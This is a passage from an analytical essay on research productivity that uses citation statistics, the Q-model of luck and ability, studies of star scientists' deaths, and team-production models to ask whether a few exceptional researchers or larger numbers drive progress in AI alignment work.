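Another problem is that citations take time to accumulate. In Radicchi and colleagues' data, nuclear physics articles from 2004 had seven citations on average, those from 1999 had eleven, and those from 1990 had fourteen. Some papers, known as "sleeping beauties", go unnoticed for many years before people recognise them as seminal. Technical AI safety roughly doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, so a lot of its work is too recent to judge well by citations.

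Even a perfect count of influence would not measure how far a paper moved a problem forward. Later authors cite a survey because it saves them from reading forty papers. A proof that a popular approach cannot work may save a field years of effort but attract few citations, because people stop working on that approach.

No one knows how citations convert into value. Suppose that a researcher's value is her citation count raised to the power k. If citations are log-normal, value is too, with σ multiplied by k. The Gini coefficient of 0.70 implies a σ of about 1.47 for citations. The top 1% of researchers would then produce about 6% of the value if k is 0.5, 20% if k is 1, and 45% if k is 1.5. Two people can therefore accept the same data and reach very different conclusions about exceptional researchers, if one thinks 1,000 citations are worth only three times as much as 100 and the other thinks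 they are worth much more than ten times as much.

### Citations in AI safety

There seems to be no published figure for how citations are divided among AI safety researchers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure related things.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 authors, 78% had only one paper in the collection. The study's main result on concentration is that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authorship linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. This measures how much those authors connect the two groups, not how much of the research they do. Most of the 58% reflects the shape of the network, because the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the "safety"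 and "ethics" labels at random. The study used no citation data and left out preprints.

Citations are unevenly spread across institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six leading American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. Across all generative AI research, OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper, Anthropic 131 and the universities 22. An institution's total doesn't show how the credit is divided among its staff, and these companies have computing power and models that universities lack.

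The same study shows how much such totals depend on which papers the data include. The bibliographic database OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to gather them from the company's website. They also noticed that their data omitted an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. Their total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research was 17,709, so including this paper would have raised it by nearly three quarters. Citations in this field are also ambiguous. Training models to follow instructions, for example, is alignment research, but it also makes better products, and a citation count does not separate the two.

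Correcting for differences between subfields would also be difficult. In a collection of 692 papers on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found a median of 13 citations for general work on fairness and 2.5 for work on graph-based methods. Alignment probably has similar gaps. If the dozen or so researchers in agent foundations together wrote 36 papers a year, no paper could gain more than 36 citations a year from within their specialty, however important it was. A paper on a popular interpretability method can get citations from thousands of machine-learning researchers with no particular interest in safety.

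Much of the field's work never enters the usual databases. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety when they assembled 1,780 safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers because new work often appears as preprints and blog posts. Other work stays inside companies. Strauss and colleagues found signs that AI laboratories and universities published less between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, and they cite a suggestion that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. An engineer who builds a company's internal system for monitoring its models and a theorist who writes only on forums may both have no citations. Citation data therefore miss many members of both groups whose relative importance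 is in dispute.

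## Ability, luck and resources as causes of unequal output

The top 1% of authors hold about a fifth of all citations, but a funder cannot tell from this whether the same people would reach the top again if they started over. If they would not, a field that recruits highly cited researchers is paying for luck, or for laboratories and assistants that those researchers may leave behind when they move.

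### Three ways to get a heavy tail

At least three processes can make output very unequal, and only one of them starts from differences in ability.

The physicist William Shockley described that process in 1957. He found that the number of papers per scientist in research laboratories roughly followed a log-normal distribution, and explained this by listing eight things a scientist has to do well in order to publish. They include thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and persisting when a journal asks for changes. If the eight contributions multiply, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each publishes about 26 times as much.

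Cumulative advantage can produce unequal output even among researchers of equal ability. The sociologist Robert Merton named it the Matthew effect in 1968, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will receive more. He wrote mainly about credit. When a famous scientist and an obscure one make the same discovery, the famous one gets most of the recognition. Recognition then brings grants, students and better jobs, which lead to more work that people can recognise. Price's 1976 model of citations expresses the same idea mathematically.

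Early luck can lead to large differences in funding between equally able researchers. Suppose two such researchers start with one grant each, and each new grant goes to one of them with a probability equal to that researcher's share of the grants so far. They are equally likely to win the first new grant, but the winner then has a two-thirds chance of winning the next. After many rounds, every possible division of the grants is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one researcher holds at least three quarters of them.

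Chance alone can also produce a heavy tail, but only if a single random event can have a very large effect. If each researcher's number of papers were drawn at random from a Poisson distribution with a mean of five, the top 1% would write about 2.4% of the papers, compared with the 10.8% that Kwiek and Roszka found in Poland. Citations vary much more, because one paper can receive hundreds of times as many as another. If everyone wrote a single paper, and its citations were drawn at random from the log-normal curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted, the top 1% of authors would receive 12% of the citations even if all were equally able.

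### What the shape of the distribution can reveal

Some researchers have tried to infer the cause of unequal output from the shape of its distribution. Much of this work concerns job performance in general. In 2012 Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued, from 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, that individual performance follows a power law rather than the bell curve that personnel psychologists usually assume. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013), in *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality*, replied that the way O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance might have produced the extreme skew. They list seven conditions that a measure must meet to support conclusions about how performance varies, including that it must reflect what people actually do, cover the full range of performers and compare people in similar jobs.

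Counts of papers or prizes often fail the condition about the full range, because they leave out people who never published or never won anything. This omission alone can create skew. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and a profession admits only people more than two standard deviations above the mean. About 94% of its members will be between two and three standard deviations above the mean, and the other 6% will be higher. Ability within the profession will be strongly skewed to the right, although it is symmetrical in the whole population.

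Testing only two curves against each other can also mislead, because a power law will beat a bell curve on skewed data even when a third curve fits better than either. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, therefore compared seven curves on 229 samples containing about 625,000 people. They concluded that a curve whose tail eventually falls off exponentially, which makes extreme performers rarer than under a power law, best described 75% of the samples. They inferred that output is unequal mainly because some people add to their totals at a faster steady rate than others, not because past success breeds more success.

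This inference is shaky. The direct statistical comparison favoured an exponential tail in only 31% of the samples and left 59% undecided. A tie-breaking rule, which picks less flexible curves over more flexible ones such as the log-normal, then placed most of the undecided samples in the exponential group. In mathematics, statistics and genetics, the comparison clearly favoured the log-normal without this rule. The results do support the narrower claim that occupations differ. Joo and colleagues classified six of the eight samples of bank tellers as following a bell curve or one of the curves they group with it.

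Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis took a similar approach to research grants in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026). They examined award totals for 524 biologists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,323 computer scientists funded by the National Science Foundation, the main American funders of the two fields. A log-normal fitted best in both groups, and a power law did not fit. They interpret this as a sign of demanding but fairly open competition, in which skill has repeated chances to accumulate. But a log-normal can appear whenever many gains multiply, whatever their source, so the gains could come from skill or from earlier grants that paid for better equipment and more staff.

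One of their results is weak evidence that funders' decisions affect the shape of the distribution. Among biologists who won their first award between 1996 and 2000, around the time the NIH's budget doubled, a geometric distribution fitted slightly better than a log-normal, although the log-normal also fitted adequately. The geometric distribution has a thinner tail and arises when everyone has the same chance of a further award, however many they already hold. If the shape did change, ability is a very unlikely explanation, because biologists' abilities would have had to become more equal for five years and then less equal again.

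### The Q-model

Following the same people over many papers is a better way to separate lasting differences from luck. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) did this for 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least twenty years. The study measured each paper by the citations it received in its first ten years.

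Their main finding was that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. They found no sign that physicists got gradually better before their greatest success or stayed better after it.

This looks like evidence for pure luck, and Sinatra and colleagues tested that explanation first. They supposed that the impact of every paper was a random draw from the same pool, so that scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote. But scientists who had written equally many papers differed far too much for this to be true. Some of those with about 100 papers had one well-cited paper after another, and others had almost none. The researchers therefore gave each scientist a personal factor, Q:

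c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper has after ten years. Q is the same for all of a researcher's papers, while p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution shared by all researchers. A highly cited paper usually needs both a high Q and a lucky draw of p.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln c = ln Q + ln p. Since Q and p were uncorrelated in the fit, their variances add up. The estimated variance was 0.21 for ln Q and 0.93 for ln p, so Q explains 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variation in the impact of single papers, measured on the logarithmic scale. For the average over n papers, the share is

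0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n),

which comes to 87% for thirty papers. (Some of the captions label the standard deviations, 0.46 and 0.95, as variances. Anyone who puts those numbers into the formula will get 33% for a single paper.)

The two answers differ because a researcher's Q is the same in all thirty papers, while her good and bad draws of p mostly cancel out. Averaging thirty independent draws of p divides their variance by thirty but does not change the variance of Q. Luck can therefore mostly determine which papers are breakthroughs even if some scientists are reliably better than others over a career.

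The same variances imply that a long, consistently good record is stronger evidence of a lasting difference than one spectacular paper. If one of these physicists publishes a paper with twenty times the typical number of citations, the best estimate of her Q is only about 1.7 times the typical value, because a success of that size usually involves a lot of luck. If she has written thirty papers that average three times the typical number (again on the logarithmic scale), the best estimate rises to 2.6 times the typical value.

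The lasting differences are also smaller than the inequality in citations might suggest. If all the physicists wrote the same number of papers, a variance of 0.21 would give the top 1% by Q about 3% of the expected citations. But the number of papers has a variance of 0.33 on the logarithmic scale, and physicists with a high Q tend to write slightly more. Together, lasting differences in quantity and quality would give the top 1% about 7% of the expected citations, or about 7.5 times as many per person as everyone else.

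An example from Sinatra and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A physicist with a Q of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect her best one to receive about 250 citations, while one with a Q of 1.2 can expect about 30. In the fitted distribution, about one physicist in 700 has a Q of at least 10, and a Q of 1.2 is near the bottom 5%. Yet the expected citations of their best papers differ only about eightfold, far less than the 50-to-one ratio that supporters of the weak version might hope for. These figures probably understate the differences among everyone who tries research, since the sample contains only people who kept publishing for twenty years. They would also understate differences in the value of papers if value rises much faster than citations.

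### Luck in other careers

In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) applied the Q-model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science, and found that luck varied more than Q in all of them. Luck accounted for 51% of the variation in the success of single works for classical musicians and 55% for book authors. In the scientific fields, its share ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in astronomy.

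The researchers describe their results as consistent with the earlier work, but the two fits differ for physics, where luck's share for a single paper is 82% in the first and 54% in the second. The table shows how much of the variation Q explains under each fit.

| Number of papers averaged | Physicists with careers of at least 20 years (variances 0.21 and 0.93) | Physicists with at least ten papers (variances 0.383 and 0.454) |
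|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 46% |
| 5 | 53% | 81% |
| 10 | 69% | 89% |
| 30 | 87% | 96% |

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of researchers. Janosov and colleagues drew on all of physics, so their Q may also reflect whether someone works in a heavily or lightly cited branch. A fit for psychology, which appears in their supplement but not in the main comparison, would put luck's share at 73%. It would be unwise to rely on the exact percentage for any field. Both fits still imply that luck dominates in a single paper and that persistent differences between researchers dominate over a long career.

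### Hot streaks

In the Q-model, a researcher's Q never changes. Sinatra and colleagues tested this on 823 physicists with at least fifty papers by estimating Q separately from the first and second halves of each career. For 95% of the physicists, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce if Q were constant.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examines where people's best works fall in relation to each other. Among 20,040 scientists, each of a scientist's three most-cited papers was equally likely to come anywhere in their career, as the Q-model implies. But a scientist's two most-cited papers came one directly after the other 1.57 times as often as they would have by chance. This clustering disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the papers within each career, and a model with a fixed personal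 level cannot reproduce it.

They could reproduce it by giving each person one period, at a random point in the career, when her typical level was higher. When they fitted this model to real careers, 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and about two thirds of those had only one. Streaks typically lasted around 3.7 years. Papers written during a streak received more citations, but scientists did not write more of them. One possible cause is that a person finds a very good idea and gets several papers out of it. Another is that readers who discover one famous paper also cite those she wrote around the same time, which would require no change in the quality of her work.

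These two findings are compatible, because a streak that can start anywhere in a career and takes up a fifth of it will often make little difference to a comparison between the two halves. But they have different implications for hiring a researcher on the strength of recent successes. If a paper needs several years to collect its citations, a streak of 3.7 years may well be over by the time it is visible in the data, and the new employer will then get the researcher's ordinary level. Still, nearly everyone in the sample had a streak, and people with a higher ordinary level also reached a higher level during theirs, so streaks do not remove the lasting differences between people.

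### Whether Q measures ability

Q measures what stays constant about a researcher and p what varies between her papers, so they don't correspond exactly to talent and luck. Being consistently good at choosing problems raises her Q, even though the model describes the choice of project as random. If she has one brilliant insight in her life, the model treats it as luck.

Janosov and colleagues' film data show how much Q can reflect besides ability. Christopher Nolan had the highest Q of any director, at 1,719, while Michael Curtiz, who made *Casablanca*, had a Q of 4.8. The researchers treat Curtiz as someone who had one lucky success. But a large part of the gap must come from how they measured a film's impact, which was by the number of users of the website IMDb who had rated it. People who rate films online mostly watch recent ones, and Curtiz died in 1962, long before IMDb existed. For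 scientists, a famous university, a well-funded laboratory or a fashionable subfield could raise Q in the same way. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far Q depends on such things, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, goes further and shows that something like Q can appear even when no one has any talent. He simulated 1,000 scientists who each published 25 papers at the same time. The first round of citations went to papers at random. In each later round, authors copied citations from the round before, and were more likely to copy a citation if the cited scientist had more total citations (in proportion to the logarithm of that total). One citation in ten was a self-citation. The simulation covered ten years in 20 rounds of about six months each.

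In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If papers were draws from a common pool, the chance of this would be only 0.2%. Simkin analysed the simulated careers in the same way as the physicists' real ones and found similar distributions of Q and p. Someone who saw only the citation counts would have concluded that some of these identical scientists were much better than others.

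Simkin also found an error in the original argument for the Q-model. Sinatra and colleagues had plotted how a scientist's best paper relates to the average of her others, and the curve they calculated for pure luck was far from the data. According to Simkin, they had averaged over the wrong variable. The corrected curve for pure luck is much closer to the Q-model's, though the Q-model still fits the data better.

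The simulation proves that consistent success in citations does not establish consistent ability, but it doesn't show that real citations arise this way. Simkin supports the assumption of copying with earlier work on misprints that spread from one reference list to another, which suggested that authors copy about 80% of their citations. His own figures, though, are evidence against a purely random process. Of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, six (27%) were on a list that contained only 0.93% of mathematicians. That is about 29 times what chance would give. The other sixteen were missing, including Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. At least in mathematics, citation counts seem to help identify exceptional researchers but miss most of them.

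### Grants and research staff

Grant competitions come close to an experiment on how much early success helps a researcher, because the last applicant to win and the first to lose have nearly identical scores. The sociologist Thijs Bol and colleagues compared such applicants in a 2018 study of early-career grants in the Netherlands. In the eight years after the competition, narrow winners collected more than twice as much further funding as narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the winners' achievements with the first grant explained this difference. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for other grants less often.

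This is good evidence that funding compounds among people of about equal promise. Bol and colleagues measured funding, not discoveries, so it is less clear how much of the inequality in discoveries this compounding explains. Doubling someone's funding once is also far too little to create a fifty-fold gap, but advantages can multiply, as abilities do in Shockley's account, and three separate doublings would make a factor of eight.

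Much of the money pays for people. Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined data on the jobs and publications of 78,802 professors at 262 American universities. Professors at prestigious universities publish more, which the researchers attributed mainly to their having more funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The difference was greatest in fields where research group members normally publish with the head of the group. The number of papers that professors wrote without their group members hardly increased with prestige, and neither did the output of individual group members.

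If professors at elite universities published more only because they were more able, we would expect them to write many more papers without their groups too. Their ability may lie in leading a group, or they may have large groups because good students want to work with them. But under full counting, a professor who writes two papers of her own and puts her name to one from each of eight group members has ten papers, while an otherwise identical colleague with three group members has five. Part of a star researcher's apparent output therefore comes from the size of the group. Group size also affects the estimates from the Q-model. In that fit, the number of papers varied more between physicists than Q did, and extra staff can increase the number of papers more easily than any other part of a record.

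Fields differ in how much such resources matter. Zhukov and colleagues found that the top-ranked departments took a larger share of the awards in biology than in computer science, which they attribute to the higher cost of running a biology laboratory. Alignment researchers also differ in how much they depend on resources. A theorist needs little equipment and few staff, so her record is mostly her own work. A researcher at a large AI company depends on its models, computing power and engineers, and an employer who hires her because of the papers she wrote there can't assume that she will be equally productive without those resources.

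### What happens when stars disappear

If star researchers owe their output mainly to luck and resources, others should be able to replace them. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined this using the sudden or unexpectedly early deaths of eminent scientists as a natural experiment.

Their 2010 study covered 112 star researchers in the life sciences. After a star died, the quality-adjusted output of the star's co-authors fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close a co-author's topics were to the star's than on whether the two had worked in the same place, which suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. For a star with forty co-authors, this loss equals the output of two or three people, on top of the star's own. A star is therefore considerably more valuable than their own publications show, although the co-authors kept most of their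 output after the star's death.

A second study, from 2019, followed the research areas of 452 stars. After a star died, co-authors published less in the area, but researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These researchers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while the leader was alive. A star can therefore do excellent work while holding back other people's, and the papers that appear after the death are a rough measure of what the field had been missing.

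These studies are limited evidence about alignment for two reasons. The stars were already established when they died, so the studies can show whether an existing area still needed them, but not whether someone else would have founded it. The life sciences also have many trained people who can move into an area when it opens up. Agent foundations had only about a dozen active people in 2025, so if a leading figure died or left, there might be no one to fill the gap.

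From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost several of their best scientists, while others lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the effects and found no evidence that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed became less productive, even when the colleagues they lost had been outstanding. Doctoral students in mathematics, however, had worse careers if their department had lost eminent professors. In a later study, he found that the affected departments as a whole produced less for decades, and that losing star scientists was especially damaging. Wartime bombing of university buildings did less harm, and the departments recovered from it.

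Established colleagues seem to have managed without the stars in their departments, but students could not easily replace the training they would have received. Recruitment may also have contributed to the lasting damage, if good scientists were less willing to join a department that had lost its best people. In this case at least, people were much harder to replace than buildings and equipment, which is difficult to explain if stars owed their success only to their resources. But part of what the departments lost was the stars' ability to train and attract other researchers, which is most valuable in a field that has room for those researchers.

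## When many researchers can replace a few exceptional ones

Even if some researchers are far more productive than others and would remain so in any job, whether those few people would be enough for a field depends on how researchers' contributions combine. Bradley and Aguinis (2022), in *Team Performance*, describe the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification of group tasks. In an additive task, the group's performance is the sum of its members' work. In a disjunctive task, it depends on the most competent member, and in a conjunctive task, the least competent member limits the whole group.

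### A field of 1,000 researchers under three rules

In a field of 1,000 researchers whose output follows a log-normal distribution, the ten most productive would produce about 9% of the total if the spread (the σ of the earlier examples) were 1, and about 37% if it were 2. A spread of about 1.2 matched the Polish publication data and about 1.5 matched worldwide citations, so a spread of 2 is more unequal than either.

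If contributions add up, the other 990 researchers produce 91% of the total with a spread of 1, and 63% with a spread of 2. At the higher spread, each of the top ten produces on average as much as 59 of the others, which is more than the 50-to-one ratio used to illustrate the weak version of the claim. Yet a funder who kept only those ten would lose nearly two thirds of the field's output. The top ten's share reaches half at a spread of 2.3 and 90% at a spread of 3.6.

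If only the best contribution counts, extra people matter much less. The largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51 for n = 100, 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 3.85 for n = 10,000. With a spread of 1, the best researcher's typical output is e raised to these powers, or about 12, 26 and 47 times the median. Increasing headcount from 100 to 10,000 therefore makes the best result only about four times as good. A field of 100 people could match one of 1,000 by recruiting people whose median output is about twice as high.

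A heavier tail makes extra people more valuable under this rule, because each newcomer has a small chance of being far better than anyone before. With a spread of 2, the best of 100 people is typically about 150 times the median, the best of 1,000 about 650 times, and the best of 10,000 about 2,200 times. Each tenfold increase in headcount improves the best result three- or fourfold, compared with about twofold when the spread is 1.

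If the weakest member limits the result, adding people makes the result worse. The logarithm of output is symmetric around the median, so the weakest of 1,000 people typically produces 1/26 of the median, and the weakest of 10,000 only 1/47. The table compares the rules for a spread of 1.

| Rule | 1,000 researchers | 10,000 researchers | 1,000 researchers after the top ten leave |
|---|---|---|---|
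| Contributions add up | 1,650 | 16,500 | 1,500 |
| Only the best counts | 26 | 47 | 10 |
| The weakest limits the result | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

If ten people leave, the field loses 9% of its output if contributions add up, but about 60% if only the best researcher's contribution counts. In the second case, a funder who knew who the best researcher was could dismiss the other 999 without losing any output. But if the funder kept ten people at random, the best of them would typically produce only about five times the median.

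### Which rule research follows

In his newsletter Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni distinguishes strong-link problems, where the best work determines the outcome, from weak-link problems, where the worst does. Food safety is a weak-link problem, because good food from one factory does not help people poisoned by food from another. Music is a strong-link problem, because people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. Mastroianni thinks science is also a strong-link problem. Scientists dropped theories such as phlogiston and the luminiferous ether once better ones were available, however many people had worked on them.

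Mastroianni holds this view but does not recommend a small scientific elite. He objects to peer review and grant panels because they filter out some of the best research along with the worst, and he compares the right policy for strong-link problems to letting a thousand flowers bloom. Someone who agrees that only the best research matters but distrusts the people who select it has a reason to let more researchers in.

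Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example of strong-link progress in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He recalls making neural networks larger, giving them more data and plotting the results. He says anyone could have done these experiments if told they were important, and that a single-digit number of people drove the whole field forward by realising that they were. He also says he was no better at programming or coming up with research ideas than the hundreds of people he worked with. If so, a recruiter looking for the best programmer or the most inventive researcher might well have passed him over.

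A reader of Mastroianni's newsletter objected that science also has to answer many small empirical questions, where the average quality of research matters. The reader mentioned a doctor who complains that the research behind some very common prescriptions is weak, despite hundreds of papers on the drugs. A brilliant paper on one drug would not improve the research on the others.

Alignment probably includes work of every kind. A reliable way to detect deception in AI models would be a strong-link contribution, since every developer could use the best method and ignore the others. Searching a model for dangerous behaviour is closer to an additive task, as long as the testers look in different places. Keeping a deployed system safe can be a weak-link problem if one overlooked flaw is enough to cause a disaster. Mastroianni also concedes that bad ideas can waste resources for longer than a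 human lifetime before better ones replace them. Developers who have to choose a safety method this year cannot wait that long.

### Chains in which every task has to succeed

The best-known economic model of weak links is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considered production processes in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task on average. If we leave out equipment, the expected output of a chain with n tasks is

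n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly.

The effects of small differences in skill compound in such a chain. In a process with ten tasks, workers with a q of 0.99 preserve 90% of the product's value, and workers with a q of 0.95 preserve 60%. With fifty tasks, the figures are 61% and 8%. A project with many steps can therefore justify paying a lot for people who are slightly more reliable.

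In the model, putting strong people together also produces more value, because a strong worker adds more to a team whose other members are also strong. Suppose there are two projects with two tasks each, and four workers, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. Pairing workers with the same q preserves 0.81 of one project's value and 0.25 of the other's, for a total of 1.06. Mixed pairs preserve 0.45 each, for a total of 0.90.

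None of this shows that a field should be small. Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef in a production chain, but that firms can copy the whole chain as often as they like. A hundred equally good teams then produce a hundred times as much as one.

More researchers can also make up for lower quality within a chain if they can tell which attempts have failed. If three people each have a 70% chance of completing a task, and their failures are independent, at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. A team could do this with code that has good tests or a proof that a computer can check. It would not work for an argument whose flaws nobody on the team can recognise, because the team would not know which attempt to keep. This is one reason headcount may be more useful in empirical safety work than in conceptual alignment work.

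Kremer considers a related case in which workers inspect products at each stage and discard defective ones. The most skilled workers then take the last stages, where a mistake would waste the most earlier work. One of his examples is Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt added the face and hands. This arrangement needs both an exceptional painter and several competent ones.

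Whether numbers can replace skill can also vary between jobs in the same economy. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* describes a model by the economist Garett Jones that adds a "foolproof" sector, including cleaning and gardening, where less skilled workers are slower but do not ruin the product. A couple of them can replace one skilled worker in that sector, but no number of them can do so in an O-ring job. Research contains tasks of both kinds, so it is better to ask whether numbers can replace quality in a particular task than in a whole field.

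### Dividing up a single project

Even when people can share most of a project, the rest may have to happen in order. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors cannot speed up the part of a computation that has to run in sequence. His argument applies to people too. If a share s of the work is serial and n people split the rest evenly, they finish faster than one person by a factor of

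1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If 20% of the work must be done in sequence, ten people are 3.6 times as fast as one, 100 people are 4.8 times as fast, and a group of any size is at most five times as fast.

A project of 100 working weeks might consist of 20 weeks choosing the question and interpreting results, which one person has to do, and 80 weeks of coding and experiments, which can be divided among staff. Ten people would finish it in 28 weeks. Adding more staff would save at most eight more weeks, whereas a lead researcher who did the first part twice as fast would save ten. If she worked alone and was faster only at that part, the project would take 90 weeks instead of 100. She therefore shortens the project by about 36% with a team but only 10% alone, so hiring her strengthens the case for hiring engineers as well.

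Amdahl's formula leaves out the time people spend coordinating. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may have to coordinate. That is 45 pairs for ten people, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000.

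If every pair had to coordinate, a project could reach a point where adding staff reduced its output. Suppose each person spends 1% of her time on each colleague. Ten people then do the work of about nine, and fifty do the work of about 25. A hundred people spend 99% of their time coordinating and together do as much as one person working alone.

Managers avoid most of this coordination by dividing people into groups. Splitting 100 people into ten groups of ten, whose leaders also coordinate with each other, reduces the number of links from 4,950 to 495. A research field needs even fewer, because anyone can read a paper without meeting its authors. Amdahl's and Brooks's limits are good reasons not to assign 1,000 people to one experiment, but 1,000 people can still run 100 different experiments in teams of ten.

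### What happens when researchers work in teams

Research has moved steadily towards teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) reports that teams wrote 17.5% of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000, although social scientists rarely need the expensive equipment that might explain teamwork in physics. Across 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, teams' work was typically cited more often than individuals' work, and this advantage grew over time. Teams also took the lead in exceptionally influential work, including in areas where solo authors used to produce most of it.

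This is evidence against the idea that nobody can help a lone genius, but it does not show that teams make better use of people. A five-author paper would need five times as many citations as a solo paper to match it per author. Team members also usually work on several papers at once, so dividing by the number of authors can understate their productivity. Comparing citations per paper or per author does not show what the same people would have achieved separately.

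Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019) came closer to testing how abilities combine. They followed people through different collaborations in 24 million papers and 3.9 million American patents, estimated each person's citation impact, and compared it with the impact of the teams that person joined. Teamwork had a large advantage, but the advantage shrank as the differences between team members grew. A team's impact depended more on its less-cited members than on its most-cited ones, and was typically close to the harmonic mean of their individual levels.

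The harmonic mean is much closer to the lowest value than the ordinary average is. For a pair with levels of 10 and 90, the average is 50 and the harmonic mean is 2/(1/10 + 1/90) = 18. If we set aside the general advantage of teams, two researchers at 90 and two at 10 would produce papers with impacts of 90 and 10 when paired with their equals, but two papers with impacts of only 18 when each pair has one researcher from each level. This pattern resembles Kremer's model and gives a laboratory a reason to be selective.

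But causation could partly run the other way, since a famous professor might save her best ideas for projects with other leading scientists and give students the safer ones. Citations also don't measure what the students learn. If two of them go on to lead their own groups, a mixed team may have been the best use of the professor's time.

Team performance varies as much as this kind of matching would suggest. Bradley and Aguinis compared 274 distributions of team performance, covering 200,825 teams in areas such as sport, politics, firefighting and customer service, and found that only 11% followed a bell curve. If people joined teams at random and their contributions simply added up, teams would differ less than individuals, because strong and weak members would partly cancel out. With a spread of 1, the standard deviation of output is 131% of the average for individuals but only 41% for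 random teams of ten. Star teams may therefore reflect matching or interaction between their members, but better equipment or a larger market could also explain them, so the shape of the distribution is only weak evidence for matching or interaction.

### Whether small teams produce more original work

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, argued that large teams mostly extend existing ideas while small ones are more likely to open new directions. They measured this with a disruption index. Let i be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and k the number that cite only its references. The index is

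D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

If 100 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 80 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means that later papers almost always cited the new paper without the earlier work, and a score near −1 means that they almost always cited both.

Wu and colleagues found that, among 24 million papers, those by single authors were 72% more likely than average to be in the most disruptive 5%, while those by teams of ten were 72% less likely. But teams of ten were 50% more likely than average to write a highly cited paper. Disruption also fell with team size among papers by the same person, so the pattern was not just due to more original people preferring to work alone. Engineering and computer science, the fields most like empirical safety work, were consistent exceptions, but they publish mainly in conference proceedings, which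 Wu and colleagues note their database left out. In separate data on software projects, disruption did fall as teams grew.

Later critics have disputed the disruption index itself. When a paper has a longer reference list, later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of those references too, which lowers its disruption score (D). A reanalysis, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), found that the effect of team size was only about 0.09 standard deviations, and in the opposite direction.

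Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, make the same objection using about 47 million publications. Larger teams cite more references, so they randomly deleted references from these teams' papers until the lists were as short as single authors' lists. Disruption then rose with team size. Deleting references also changes which later papers count towards the index, so Huang and Xie do not treat this as proof that long reference lists caused the original result. They also devised an index that compares a paper with its references one at a time and averages the scores. By that measure, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

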